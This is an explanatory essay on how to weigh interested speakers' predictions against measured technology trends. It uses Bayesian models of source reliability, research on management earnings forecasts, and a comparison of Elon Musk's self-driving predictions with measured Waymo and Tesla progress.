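# Speaker credibility and trend evidence in forecasting technology progress

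## Executive predictions and measured trends

Most forecasts of how fast a technology will improve come from people who work on it or from extending a measured record into the future. Company executives make many of the forecasts that the public hears. They know their products well, but they are interested speakers, meaning people who gain when others, such as investors, customers and governments, believe their predictions. An investor who has bet against a company's shares and predicts its collapse is also an interested speaker. A trend forecast extends a measured record, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity or the number of transistors on a chip, at its past rate of change, so it doesn't depend on an executive's credibility.

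A hypothetical computer chip company has doubled the number of calculations its chips perform per dollar every year for six years. Its chief executive promises a tenfold improvement within two years. Two years later, outside engineers measure the chips and find a fourfold improvement.

Customers got only 40% of the promised performance. The trend forecast was exactly right, since yearly doubling gives a fourfold gain over two years. If the doubling continues, the chips will reach the promised tenfold gain after about 3.3 years, some sixteen months late.

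This result bears on how reliable the executive is and how fast the technology is moving, two questions that are easy to confuse. The executive overshot by a factor of 2.5, which counts against the executive's reliability, but the chips are improving as fast as they were before the speech.

Confusing the speaker's credibility with the evidence for the trend leads to two errors. One is to dismiss the trend because the speaker exaggerated. A buyer reads that the company fell far short, concludes that chip progress has stalled, and plans for no further improvement. If the doubling continues, the buyer will be off by a factor of four in another two years, a larger error than the executive's. The other is to believe the speaker because the trend is real. An investor sees that chip performance quadrupled, decides that the executive was basically right, and accepts the next promise of a tenfold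 gain at face value.

In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined the view that past hype about AI should make people expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic. He checked the original sources and found plenty of hype, mostly between 1956 and 1973, but also found that later writers commonly exaggerated what some of the best-known predictions implied. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The real optimism of the period rested partly on ideas such as the belief that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The failure of those forecasts counts against the ideas and the people who held them, but it has little bearing on a trend that someone else measured half a century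 later.

### What a measured trend is

A measured trend requires measuring the same quantity in the same way at successive dates. Choosing the quantity can be the hard part. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and ran into this problem constantly. Electricity is a good case because a kilowatt-hour is the same thing in every decade, but television sets have improved so much that the price of "a television" covers very different goods.

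Many technologies change by a roughly constant percentage each year rather than a constant amount. The chip company's record, starting from 1, is 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. On an ordinary chart, where each step up the axis adds the same amount, this looks like a flat line that suddenly shoots upward. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies by the same amount, so the climb from 1 to 2 is as tall as the climb from 32 to 64. A quantity that doubles every year therefore rises by the same height each year and forms a straight line.

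If a cost starts at p₀ and changes at a steady rate μ, then after t years it is p = p₀ × e^(μt). Taking logarithms gives log p = log p₀ + μt, a straight line with slope μ, which is negative when the cost is falling. A forecaster can therefore plot log p against time and estimate the rate from the slope. The chief executive's promise is also a straight line on this chart, but a steeper one, because it requires 1.66 doublings a year and the recorded rate is one.

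Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, and for steady growth it stays the same however large the quantity gets. Growth of 40% a year gives a doubling time of about two years. That is the pace Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, famously predicted for the number of transistors on a chip. Growth of 10% a year gives a doubling time of a little over seven years. For falling costs the equivalent is the time the cost takes to halve, and the range across technologies is huge. These figures convert some of the rates that Farmer and Lafond estimated:

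| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

Some technologies have no downward cost trend to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no overall trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three. By contrast, the price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013.

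A trend line gives a single number for each future date, and that number will nearly always be slightly wrong. Farmer and Lafond warn that when the uncertainty is large, a single number can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. A usable forecast includes an error band, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the chip company's past fluctuations support an 80% band of half a doubling either side of the fourfold forecast, the band runs from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold.

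A result is "on trend" if it falls inside the error band of a trend forecast made before anyone knew the result. An improvement of 3.2-fold would have been on trend, but a twofold improvement would have fallen outside the band and been a reason to suspect a trend break, a lasting increase or decrease in the rate. The forecaster has to fix the band in advance, since otherwise it is easy to stretch it to fit whatever happens. Bands also widen the further ahead a forecast reaches, because unpredictable changes accumulate each year. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how quickly the bands widen.

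### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How much should the chip result change anyone's mind, and about what? Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the amount. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is then a single multiplication:

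odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above one raises the claim's odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged, however dramatic the evidence sounds.

Suppose an analyst is weighing the claim that the chips are still doubling every year against the claim that progress has slowed to one doubling every two years. Before seeing the result, she puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of yearly doubling. If the chips are still doubling every year, the result has an 80% chance of falling inside the error band of 2.8 to 5.7. If progress has slowed, she should expect about a twofold improvement, and with the same scatter the chance of falling inside that band is only about 10%. The engineers report a fourfold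 improvement, which is inside the band. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, which multiplies her 3 to 1 odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

If she had heard only that the company missed its tenfold target, her odds would have stayed at 3 to 1. A miss was practically certain whether the chips were still doubling every year or had slowed down, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly one. Once she has the engineers' measurement, the miss adds nothing, because a fourfold result already means the company missed its target.

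If she had thought the company might really have sped up to the promised pace, the miss should lead her to mostly drop that idea. She should also trust the executive less as a forecaster, because people who habitually exaggerate fall short by a factor of 2.5 fairly often and careful forecasters seldom do. How much less depends on the rest of the executive's record, and she can work it out with formal models of partly reliable sources.

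The 80% and 10% in this example are invented, and real analysts usually have to guess such figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, rough upper and lower bounds on the likelihood ratio can be enough. If the analyst is only willing to say that the ratio is at least 4, her odds are still at least 12 to 1. A more serious limitation is that the rule compares only the claims that somebody has thought of. A third explanation for the fourfold result, such as a design trick that nobody can repeat, might fit the data just as well, and her 24 to 1 odds would not account for it.

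### Why a bad speaker is weak evidence against a trend

People who dismiss a trend because a speaker exaggerated it often also conclude that the opposite is true. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a summary page on the discussion forum LessWrong, Zack_M_Davis objects that a listener can't find the truth by simply reversing a conclusion reached through faulty reasoning, because there are too many ways to be wrong.

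In *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, the philosopher Adam Piovarchy separates unreliable people, whose answers have little to do with the truth, from "anti-reliable" people, whose answers are consistently false. Someone who calls every coin toss wrong would be as useful as someone who calls every toss right. But such people are very rare, because being wrong that consistently takes as much sensitivity to the truth as being right. Piovarchy thinks we imagine they are common because we watch people fail on open-ended questions, where a clueless person gets almost everything wrong. On true-or-false questions, the same person would get about half right.

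If a prediction that these chips will improve tenfold in two years is too high, any lower figure is still possible, from no improvement to ninefold. Narrowing that range to fourfold requires the measured series.

In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, Blanchard (2020) argues that it is a mistake to be unmoved on learning that a morally or intellectually suspect source shares one's belief. Piovarchy accepts a narrow version of this, for cases where the agreement shows that a bad way of forming beliefs is more common among people like oneself than one had thought. That seems right for the chip case as well. The missed promise is a good reason for an analyst to check her belief in yearly doubling if it came from six of the executive's keynotes, but she has little to re-examine if it came from six years of outside measurements.

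A speaker's motives affect how much the speaker's word adds to a claim. The LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* gives an example. An archaeologist makes a surprising claim about where a people came from, and since nobody else believes it, a reader supposes that she must have found something. Then the reader learns that a large religious community already holds the view on scriptural grounds, and loses interest. Learning of the motive cancels the boost that the claim had given. Similarly, a listener can reasonably give no weight to a promise of progress from an executive who is about to sell shares, which means assigning it a likelihood ratio of one. A ratio below one, which would make the promise evidence against progress, would need some reason to think that executives promise more when progress is worse.

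Odds also help with the opposite error, believing the speaker because the trend is real. After the fourfold result, the executive promises another tenfold improvement in two years. The measured record supports a fourfold improvement, and would do so even if the executive had said nothing. Reaching tenfold would require the chips to improve more than threefold each year, which they have never done. The only evidence for the remaining factor of 2.5 is the word of an executive whose last prediction was off by that same factor.

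### What an executive may know

An executive's prediction can still be useful because the executive has seen things that measured trends leave out. A published series stops at its last measurement, but the executive may have held a prototype that outsiders will not see for a year, knows whether the board has funded the next factory, and can help bring the forecast about by spending money on it. An executive may also know that a manufacturing method is close to its limit and not say so.

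Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) argues that expertise is a sign that good evidence exists, so a listener who already has all of that evidence and can follow it learns very little more from the expert's credentials. Suppose a sidewalk is slippery when a sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler runs only at night. Learning that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but it makes no difference to someone who already knows the sprinkler is running. Similarly, if an executive is only describing the public record, a reader who knows that record has little reason to rely on the executive's standing. Yudkowsky adds that reliance on authority never quite disappears, since a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the listener has not come across.

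An executive's prediction can be useful where a trend forecast is weakest, in anticipating a trend break. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. They recommend using expert opinion alongside trend methods, but list herding and vested interest among its sources of bias. As an example, they cite forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. An executive's private knowledge therefore helps listeners only if the executive reports it honestly.

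## How much an interested speaker's prediction should count

An analyst usually can't tell whether an executive is reporting private knowledge honestly, but she can still work out how far to believe the executive if she guesses how often an unreliable one would have said the same thing. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives the calculation for scientists whose instruments may be faulty, and it applies equally well to people.

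### A speaker who may be unreliable

Suppose the chip company's chief executive announces a working prototype that runs four times as fast as anything on sale. Nobody outside the company has seen it. Setting the announcement aside, the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that such a prototype exists (h = 0.2). She thinks there is a 30% chance that the executive is a reliable speaker (r = 0.3), and that an unreliable executive would make this announcement 90% of the time, whether or not the prototype existed (a = 0.9).

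In the model, a reliable speaker makes the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable speaker makes it with probability a, whether or not it is true. The table shows how many announcements the analyst should expect in 1,000 situations like this one. The last column is for a speaker with the same r who, if unreliable, would make the claim only 10% of the time.

| Situation | Cases | Announcements if a = 0.9 | Announcements if a = 0.1 |
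|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, speaker reliable | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Claim true, speaker unreliable | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| Claim false, speaker reliable | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim false, speaker unreliable | 560 | 504 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 130 |

The executive makes the announcement in 690 of the 1,000 cases, and the prototype exists in 186 of those, or 27%. The executive is reliable in only 60 of the 690, or 9%. So the announcement should raise the analyst's belief in the prototype slightly, from 20% to 27%, and cut her trust in the executive from 30% to 9%. In symbols:

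belief after the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

trust after the claim = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose the same claim comes from a short seller, an investor who has bet against the company's shares. An unreliable short seller would hardly ever praise the product, so a = 0.1 is a reasonable guess. The analyst's belief in the prototype should then rise to 57%, and her trust in the short seller from 30% to 46%.

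The likelihood ratio of the claim is 1 + r/((1 − r)a), which is about 1.5 for the executive and 5.3 for the short seller. In this model the ratio can't fall below one, so a promoter's claim is never evidence against what it asserts. The ratio equals one only if r is zero, because a reliable executive wouldn't announce a prototype that didn't exist, even if every unreliable one would. Ignoring an executive completely therefore amounts to being certain that the executive is unreliable.

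If a reliable speaker makes a claim with probability h and an unreliable one makes it with probability a, hearing the claim lowers trust in the speaker whenever a is larger than h. This is unfair to an honest executive with surprising news, and later confirmation only partly makes up for that. If outside engineers confirm the prototype, the analyst's trust in the executive goes to 32%, barely above where it started, because an unreliable executive would probably have made the announcement too. Her trust in the short seller goes to 81%.

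If the engineers find that there is no prototype, trust drops to zero, because a reliable speaker in this model never makes mistakes. That is too harsh for forecasts, because careful forecasters also make mistakes. Suppose instead that careful forecasters overshoot by a factor of 2.5 or more 5% of the time, and habitual exaggerators do so 50% of the time. A miss that large then has a likelihood ratio of one-tenth for the claim that the speaker is careful. After such a miss, the analyst's trust in an executive would fall from 80% to 29%, or from 30% to 4%.

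Executives also repeat themselves. If an unreliable executive decides separately each time whether to announce the prototype, a second announcement raises the analyst's estimate only from 27.0% to 27.7%. If the executive is just repeating a script, it shouldn't change her estimate at all. Agreement between different speakers is stronger evidence. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann 2005) gives a formula for several independent sources, by which four independent promoters with the same r and a would raise her estimate to 54%. Executives in one industry are rarely independent, though, since they read the same reports and court the same investors.

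People seem to reason roughly this way. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), participants heard one source after another make the same unlikely claim. Their trust in the sources fell after the first report and recovered as others agreed. It fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same low-quality school.

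Bovens and Hartmann also found that extra good news can lower belief. Suppose the claim is that the company has discovered a better way of making chips. If it has, there is a 40% chance that it will win a huge order this year and a separate 40% chance that it will set a production record. If it hasn't, each chance is 10%. Using the same h, r and a as before, the executive's unverified announcement of the order raises the analyst's belief in the discovery from 20% to 22.1%. When the executive then announces the production record, her belief falls to 21.2%. Both pieces of news were unlikely and she already doubted the speaker, so she should mostly conclude that this executive announces good news whether or not it is true, and her trust falls to 2%.

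### Speakers who are usually wrong

An unreliable speaker in this model is random, never perverse. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in 2011 that also allows for systematic liars. The listener spreads her belief over every possible reliability x between 0 and 1, where x is the probability that what the speaker says is correct. At x = 1 the speaker is always right, at 0.5 the speaker is no better than a coin toss, and at 0 the speaker is always wrong. If M is the average of this distribution, then:

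belief after the claim = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true (h = 0.2) and her average estimate of the speaker's reliability is 2/3 (M = 2/3). Hearing the speaker make the claim raises her belief in it to 33%. If M is 0.3, her belief falls to about 10%, because she takes the speaker's word as a sign that the opposite is true. The claim also changes her estimate of the speaker's reliability. If she starts with an average of 2/3 and a probability density proportional to reliability, the average falls to 0.58.

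One drawback of Olsson's model for interested speakers is that it uses the same x for true and false claims. A promoter who always says yes is right about every true claim and wrong about every false one, so no single value of x describes that person. Bovens and Hartmann's parameter a does, which makes their model the better starting point for a chief executive. Their model leaves out liars, but Piovarchy's point that consistently wrong people are very rare suggests that this does little harm.

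Both models have a deeper problem, which is that the listener judges the speaker by whether the claim fits what she already believes. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) tested how well this works by simulating listeners who heard ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true. They varied the source's true reliability and how often claims of that kind were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One listener followed Olsson's model, and another followed a version of Bovens and Hartmann's that revises trust after every report. A third kept its initial trust of about two-thirds throughout, and a fourth knew the source's true reliability.

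When listeners started out thinking the claim 50% likely, the two who revised their trust in the source were about as accurate as the one who never did. None of the three coped with a source that was usually wrong, not even the one whose model allowed for liars. This is because a listener who mildly trusts a liar starts to believe the lies. Each further lie then agrees with what she believes and raises her trust.

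Listeners who knew in advance how often such claims were true did better against liars when they used Olsson's model. But when the source was very reliable and such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the same listeners did worse than the listener with fixed trust, because their expectations outweighed the reports.

Merdes and colleagues also found that neither way of handling several reports is satisfactory. A listener who updates after each report, treating her new opinions as a fresh start, gives some reports too much or too little weight, and her final belief depends on the order in which she heard them. A listener who recalculates from scratch using all the reports avoids this, but her initial guess about the speaker keeps affecting her conclusion however many reports she hears. In the original Bovens and Hartmann model, if a speaker contradicts an earlier report,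 the listener becomes certain that the speaker is unreliable and disregards everything that speaker has said.

They concluded that listeners can't accurately estimate a speaker's reliability from their own opinions. Checking the speaker's past predictions against what happened does work.

### Cheap talk and costly commitments

A listener without such a record can still ask what the speaker stands to gain, because that largely determines a. The same executive's words can be strong or weak evidence, depending on whether they serve the executive's interests. Suppose the chief executive, asked about rumors of the fast prototype, says that there isn't one. Only 10% of unreliable executives would say so, while every reliable one would if it were true. This denial is about as strong as evidence as an endorsement from the short seller, and it should lower the analyst's belief in the prototype from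 20% to 4.5% and raise her trust in the executive from 30% to 77%.

Stock analysts treat companies in financial trouble much like this. *Financial Distress and the Credibility of Management Earnings Forecasts* reports that they essentially ignore good-news forecasts from distressed firms and overreact to bad-news ones. Giving the bad news more weight makes sense, but the same arithmetic suggests that analysts go too far in both cases.

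The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener knows that their interests differ. Suppose next year's improvement in the chips is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The executive knows the figure and wants investors to believe it is 10 percentage points higher. If investors took exact figures at face value, an executive who knew it was 50% would announce 60%. Investors know this, so they can't trust exact figures.

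The executive can still tell investors something. Suppose they understand "small" to mean below 30% and "large" to mean above it, and expect the middle of whichever range they hear, 15% or 65%. An executive who knows that the improvement will be exactly 30% would like them to expect 40%, which is 25 points from either figure, so both words serve equally well. Executives who expect more than 30% do better by saying "large" and those who expect less do better by saying "small", so they tell the truth, but only roughly.

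A finer division into categories wouldn't work in this case, because the executive would be tempted to exaggerate. If the executive wanted investors to believe a figure only 5 points above the truth, three categories would be possible. If the gap were 25 points or more, investors would learn nothing even from "small" and "large." Crawford and Sobel showed that speakers convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's, under certain assumptions about how the two sides settle on a way of talking. The theorem that such categories exist is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in its original proof and supplied a correct one.

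An executive raising money for an unproven technology probably wants investors to think it is much better than it is. On this theory, investors can learn little more from a promise of a tenfold gain than that the expected gain is large, and they may learn nothing.

Exaggerating can sometimes hurt the speaker, though. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) extends the theory by giving speakers a second channel on which misreporting leaves them worse off. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, also by Kartik, takes up a model by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks in which speakers can back up a claim by visibly wasting money.

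Attaching a cost to a prediction can make it more credible by lowering a, which in Bovens and Hartmann's model is the probability that an unreliable speaker would make the prediction. Suppose the chip company signs contracts that refund customers if the new chips aren't four times as fast by a set date. A company with a working prototype expects to refund no one, while a bluffing company expects to refund almost everyone. If only 20% of unreliable executives would sign, a falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the analyst's belief should rise to 44% instead of 27%. How much the contract adds depends on how much more it would cost a bluffer than an honest speaker. A lavish launch event costs both the same, so it adds evidence only if the executive wouldn't spend the money without being confident of earning it back.

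Costly commitments are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. An overconfident founder believes the prediction, and may put a lifetime's savings into the company or sign refund contracts for a product that never works. Where sincere overconfidence is common, *a* stays high however much the speaker risks. A commitment also counts for less when the speaker is risking shareholders' money.

The risk of lawsuits can also discourage exaggeration. In a 2011 study summarized in strategy+business' *Rosy Talk Makes Shareholders See Red*, Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman found that shareholders were more likely to sue firms that made overly optimistic statements. *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility*, a doctoral thesis, reports that executives issue more accurate and more conservative earnings forecasts before selling shares, even though they have an obvious reason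 to talk the price up, and attributes this to fear of lawsuits. That fear probably has less effect on predictions about a technology five years away, since shareholders would find it harder to show that the executive knew the prediction was false.

### Bias and consistency in numerical forecasts

Most executive predictions are numbers, such as next quarter's profit or the year a factory will open, and a number can be nearly right. The listener therefore needs to know how far off the speaker tends to be, in which direction and how consistently. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) illustrates this with two managers who forecast their companies' earnings per share. Manager A's forecasts are always three cents too low. Manager B's are one cent too low half the time and one cent too high the other half.

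| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in four forecasts (cents) | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Bias (average signed error) | −3 | 0 |
| Average size of error, ignoring sign | 3 | 1 |
| Spread of errors (standard deviation) | 0 | 1 |

B is more accurate than A, with a smaller typical error and no bias. But A is always three cents too low, so A is more useful to anyone who knows A's record. Suppose investors expect earnings of 50 cents a share and A forecasts 48. Taken literally, this is bad news, but investors who know A's record add three cents, get 51 and raise their estimate. The 51 cents is A's corrected claim, the forecast with its usual bias removed. If B forecasts 48 cents, earnings will be 47 or 49, and investors can't tell which from B's record.

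Hilary and colleagues tested whether investors reason like this, using American companies' forecasts of their own quarterly earnings from 2002 to 2010. They started with 37,286 forecasts and kept only those from chief executives who had issued forecasts for at least six quarters in the previous two years, so that each had a record to judge. That rule removed 11,245 forecasts. Other exclusions left 6,813 CEO-quarters, meaning one chief executive's forecast for one quarter.

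A chief executive counted as consistent if the executive's forecast errors over the previous two years had varied less than the errors in stock analysts' average forecast, and as accurate if the executive had come closer than the analysts more than half the time. About 85% of executives were consistent, but only 49% were accurate. Executives knew their companies well enough to miss by a similar amount each time, but their forecasts were no closer than the analysts'.

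The researchers then subtracted each executive's predictable bias from the new forecast and treated the difference between the result and analysts' expectations as the news in the forecast. They tested whether a given amount of news moved the share price further, over the three days around the announcement, when the executive had a consistent record or an accurate one. Consistency had roughly two to five times the effect of accuracy, and after accounting for consistency, the effect of accuracy on share prices was no longer statistically significant. Analysts' revisions to their own forecasts showed a similar pattern.

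Large institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistent executives, while small investors and inexperienced analysts paid more attention to accuracy. Consistency also mattered more when the bias was large, probably because a large bias is easier to notice.

The study measured what investors respond to, and investors can be wrong. Its case is also unusually favorable, because everyone learns the true figure within months and the same executive forecasts the same quantity repeatedly. Still, the principle doesn't depend on the stock market, because anyone who knows about a constant error can correct for it, which they can't do with an erratic one.

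It is usually better to measure errors in technology promises as ratios. Imagine that two chip executives have each made five promises about performance. The first overshot by factors of 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, and the second by factors of 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 4.2 and 7.8, where 0.8 means that the chips did better than promised. Both overshot by a factor of about 2.5 on average (on a logarithmic scale), so if each now promises a tenfold gain, the corrected claim is fourfold in both cases. But if the new error falls within the range of the old ones, the first executive's promise implies a gain of 3.7 to 4.3 times, and the second's implies 1.3 to 12.5 times. The first executive has never made an accurate promise but is still well worth listening to, because the errors are consistent. The second executive's corrected claim is so vague that it should count for little next to a measured trend.

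### When managers shade their forecasts

Forecasts in the earnings study were mostly biased downward, and only 20% were too high. Managers often prefer a modest target that the company can beat, and *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) links this habit to managers' plans to sell shares after the results come out. Executives who promote a new technology usually err toward optimism, because they want money or customers long before anyone can check the result.

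The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the speaker needs at the time. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, examined 955 annual earnings forecasts from 600 firms between 1996 and 2000, issued on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons.

Rogers and Stocken expected managers to bias their forecasts when they had a reason to and thought nobody would notice. They judged how hard bias was to notice by how difficult each firm's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts and how much the analysts' past errors had varied. Where earnings were hard to predict, firms in financial distress gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy firms, presumably because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Firms in industries with only a few large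 competitors gave more pessimistic ones, which might discourage new rivals. The version published in 2005 also examined managers' own share dealings and the threat of lawsuits as incentives.

Investors adjusted for some of this bias. When a forecast was better than analysts had expected, the share price rose less if the firm's circumstances suggested that the forecast was too optimistic. This adjustment seems to have been about right, because the price did not correct further over the next six weeks. When a forecast was worse than expected, investors at first took it at face value. They seem to have adjusted only later, because share prices moved over the next six weeks in the direction that the predictable bias implied.

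Investors had no good reason to trust the bad news more. The good-news forecasts were too high by an average of 1.5% of the share price and the bad-news forecasts by 1.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stocken suggested to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that investors may assume managers who bring bad news must be telling the truth.

This complicates the rule that statements against interest deserve extra weight. Pessimism can also serve a speaker's interests. An established chip maker that warns that the next generation of factories will be ruinously expensive may be right, but it also gains if potential rivals believe it. And a manager who has to admit a bad year can still understate how bad it will be, which may be why the bad-news forecasts were too optimistic. A listener therefore has to work out whether a statement is really against the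 speaker's interest before giving it extra weight.

### The limits of correcting for bias

A listener can correct for a speaker's bias only if the bias is stable. Rogers and Stocken expected a manager's previous forecast error to predict the next one, but the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant, even when they left out the many firms with no earlier forecast to compare. The firm's current circumstances were a better predictor, which suggests that an executive's bias can change when the company runs short of money. A bias also doesn't carry over from one kind of forecast to another. An executive may consistently forecast next quarter's earnings three cents too low and be wildly optimistic about a product five years away, and even a long record of quarterly forecasts can't be used to estimate the second error.

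Speakers can also respond to the correction. Once everyone divides an executive's promises by 2.5, an executive who starts telling the truth will look like a failure, so executives have to keep exaggerating. Rogers and Stocken describe a model of this by the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia. If investors know exactly what a manager stands to gain, they undo the bias completely, but the manager still has to bias the reports. If investors are unsure of the manager's motives, they can't undo the bias, and their best response is to react less to everything the manager reports.

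Getting enough observations is also a problem. Hilary and colleagues required six forecasts, which a chief executive who forecasts every quarter can produce in eighteen months. An executive who makes one four-year technology promise at a time would need 24 years. With only one finished promise, such as the tenfold gain that turned out to be fourfold, the analyst can't tell a habit of overshooting by a factor of 2.5 from a single bad guess. She may have to start from how much executives in that industry usually overshoot and adjust for the individual as results come in.

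Promises about dates are harder still, because a promise that hasn't yet come true has no final error. Suppose an executive has predicted three product launches. One came a year late, one came two years late, and the third is already six years overdue. An analyst who averages only the finished launches would move the executive's next date back by 1.5 years. That is too generous, because it leaves out the worst prediction for being so late. Counting the six years so far raises the average to at least three, and that figure will keep growing until the product appears. If the product never appears, no average delay can be calculated to correct the next date.

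## What executives predicted and what happened

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, began predicting dates for self-driving cars in 2013. For more than a decade, almost none of the milestones he predicted were reached, so there were too few completed delays to calculate a meaningful average.

### Self-driving cars

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 dated predictions about self-driving Teslas. Of the 34 that now have an outcome, he missed 28, partly met four and fully met two. The two he met had deadlines only days or months away. A Tesla drove itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, 2025, and production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, began in April 2026, though very slowly. One partly met prediction was for a paid ride service in Austin, Texas, which started on time in June 2025 but with a safety monitor in the front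 passenger seat.

The other three forecasts run to the end of December 2026, and all three look set to fail. Musk forecast millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of the year, but by December 4 Tesla had registered only 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas, where it serves the most cities. He was confident that owners could add their own cars to the network in 2026, which Tesla now expects in 2027. He also expected to cover between a quarter and half of the United States, including dozens of major cities, but Tesla runs cars without a supervisor on board in only eight metropolitan areas.

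Tesla first ran some of its Austin cars without a monitor on board in January 2026. Counting that as the date Musk's predictions came true is generous, since he usually meant something much broader, but it allows a comparison between the time he said was left and the actual time.

| When Musk spoke | Time he gave | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | about 9 years | 11 years |
| December 2015 | 2 years | 10 years |
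| May 2017 | 2 years | 9 years |
| November 2018 | about 1 year | 7 years |
| July 2020 | under 6 months | 5½ years |
| April 2022 | under 9 months | 4 years |
| July 2023 | under 6 months | 2½ years |
| October 2024 | about 1 year | 15 months |

Musk's first forecast, that self-driving cars would arrive by 2023, was proportionally one of his closest. After that, he nearly always predicted two years or less, however far away the technology was. Every year from 2017 to 2025, he predicted some form of full autonomy within about a year. He would have said so whether or not it was close, so hearing it again was almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about one). A listener couldn't have corrected for his bias either, because that requires consistent errors, and his shrank from eight years to almost nothing simply because time passed.

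Tesla investors sued in 2023, alleging that Elon Musk's statements about self-driving amounted to securities fraud. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", meaning vague corporate optimism, but allowed the investors to try again.

Meanwhile, other companies were producing measurements. California required firms testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the safety driver had to take over. Google's project, which became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles in its first report, or one every 1,244 miles. In 2020 Waymo reported 21 in about 629,000 miles, or one every 30,000, so the miles per disengagement had doubled roughly every 13 months. These data were far from ideal because the companies decided for themselves which takeovers to count. Tesla reported only 550 miles and 182 disengagements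 for 2016, and no autonomous miles in California for the next two years.

Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that it was in 14 cities by September 2026. By October it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put its driving at 50 million autonomous miles a quarter. By then, Tesla's cars had driven a total of 3.3 million miles without a supervisor, a distance Waymo covers in about six days.

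Waymo's growth is uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed figures that Waymo files with California's regulator. Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, a rate that would double the service in about 20 months. But rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Miles driven had nearly doubled in a year, because almost half of them carried no passenger. A forecaster who extrapolated miles would expect much faster growth than one who extrapolated rides, and rides are closer to what customers want.

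In April 2019 Musk promised over a million robotaxis by 2020. Someone who had concluded from his record that driverless cars were a fantasy would have been wrong by 2020, and would probably be wrong about Tesla now. Tesla's Texas fleet was about 420 vehicles in early September 2026, and the state's registry listed 1,958 three months later, a doubling about every six weeks. At that pace the fleet would pass a million at the end of 2027, but three months of data is too little to project that far, and registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers.

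### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it, but didn't say whose code he meant. The three-to-six-month window ran from June to September 2025.

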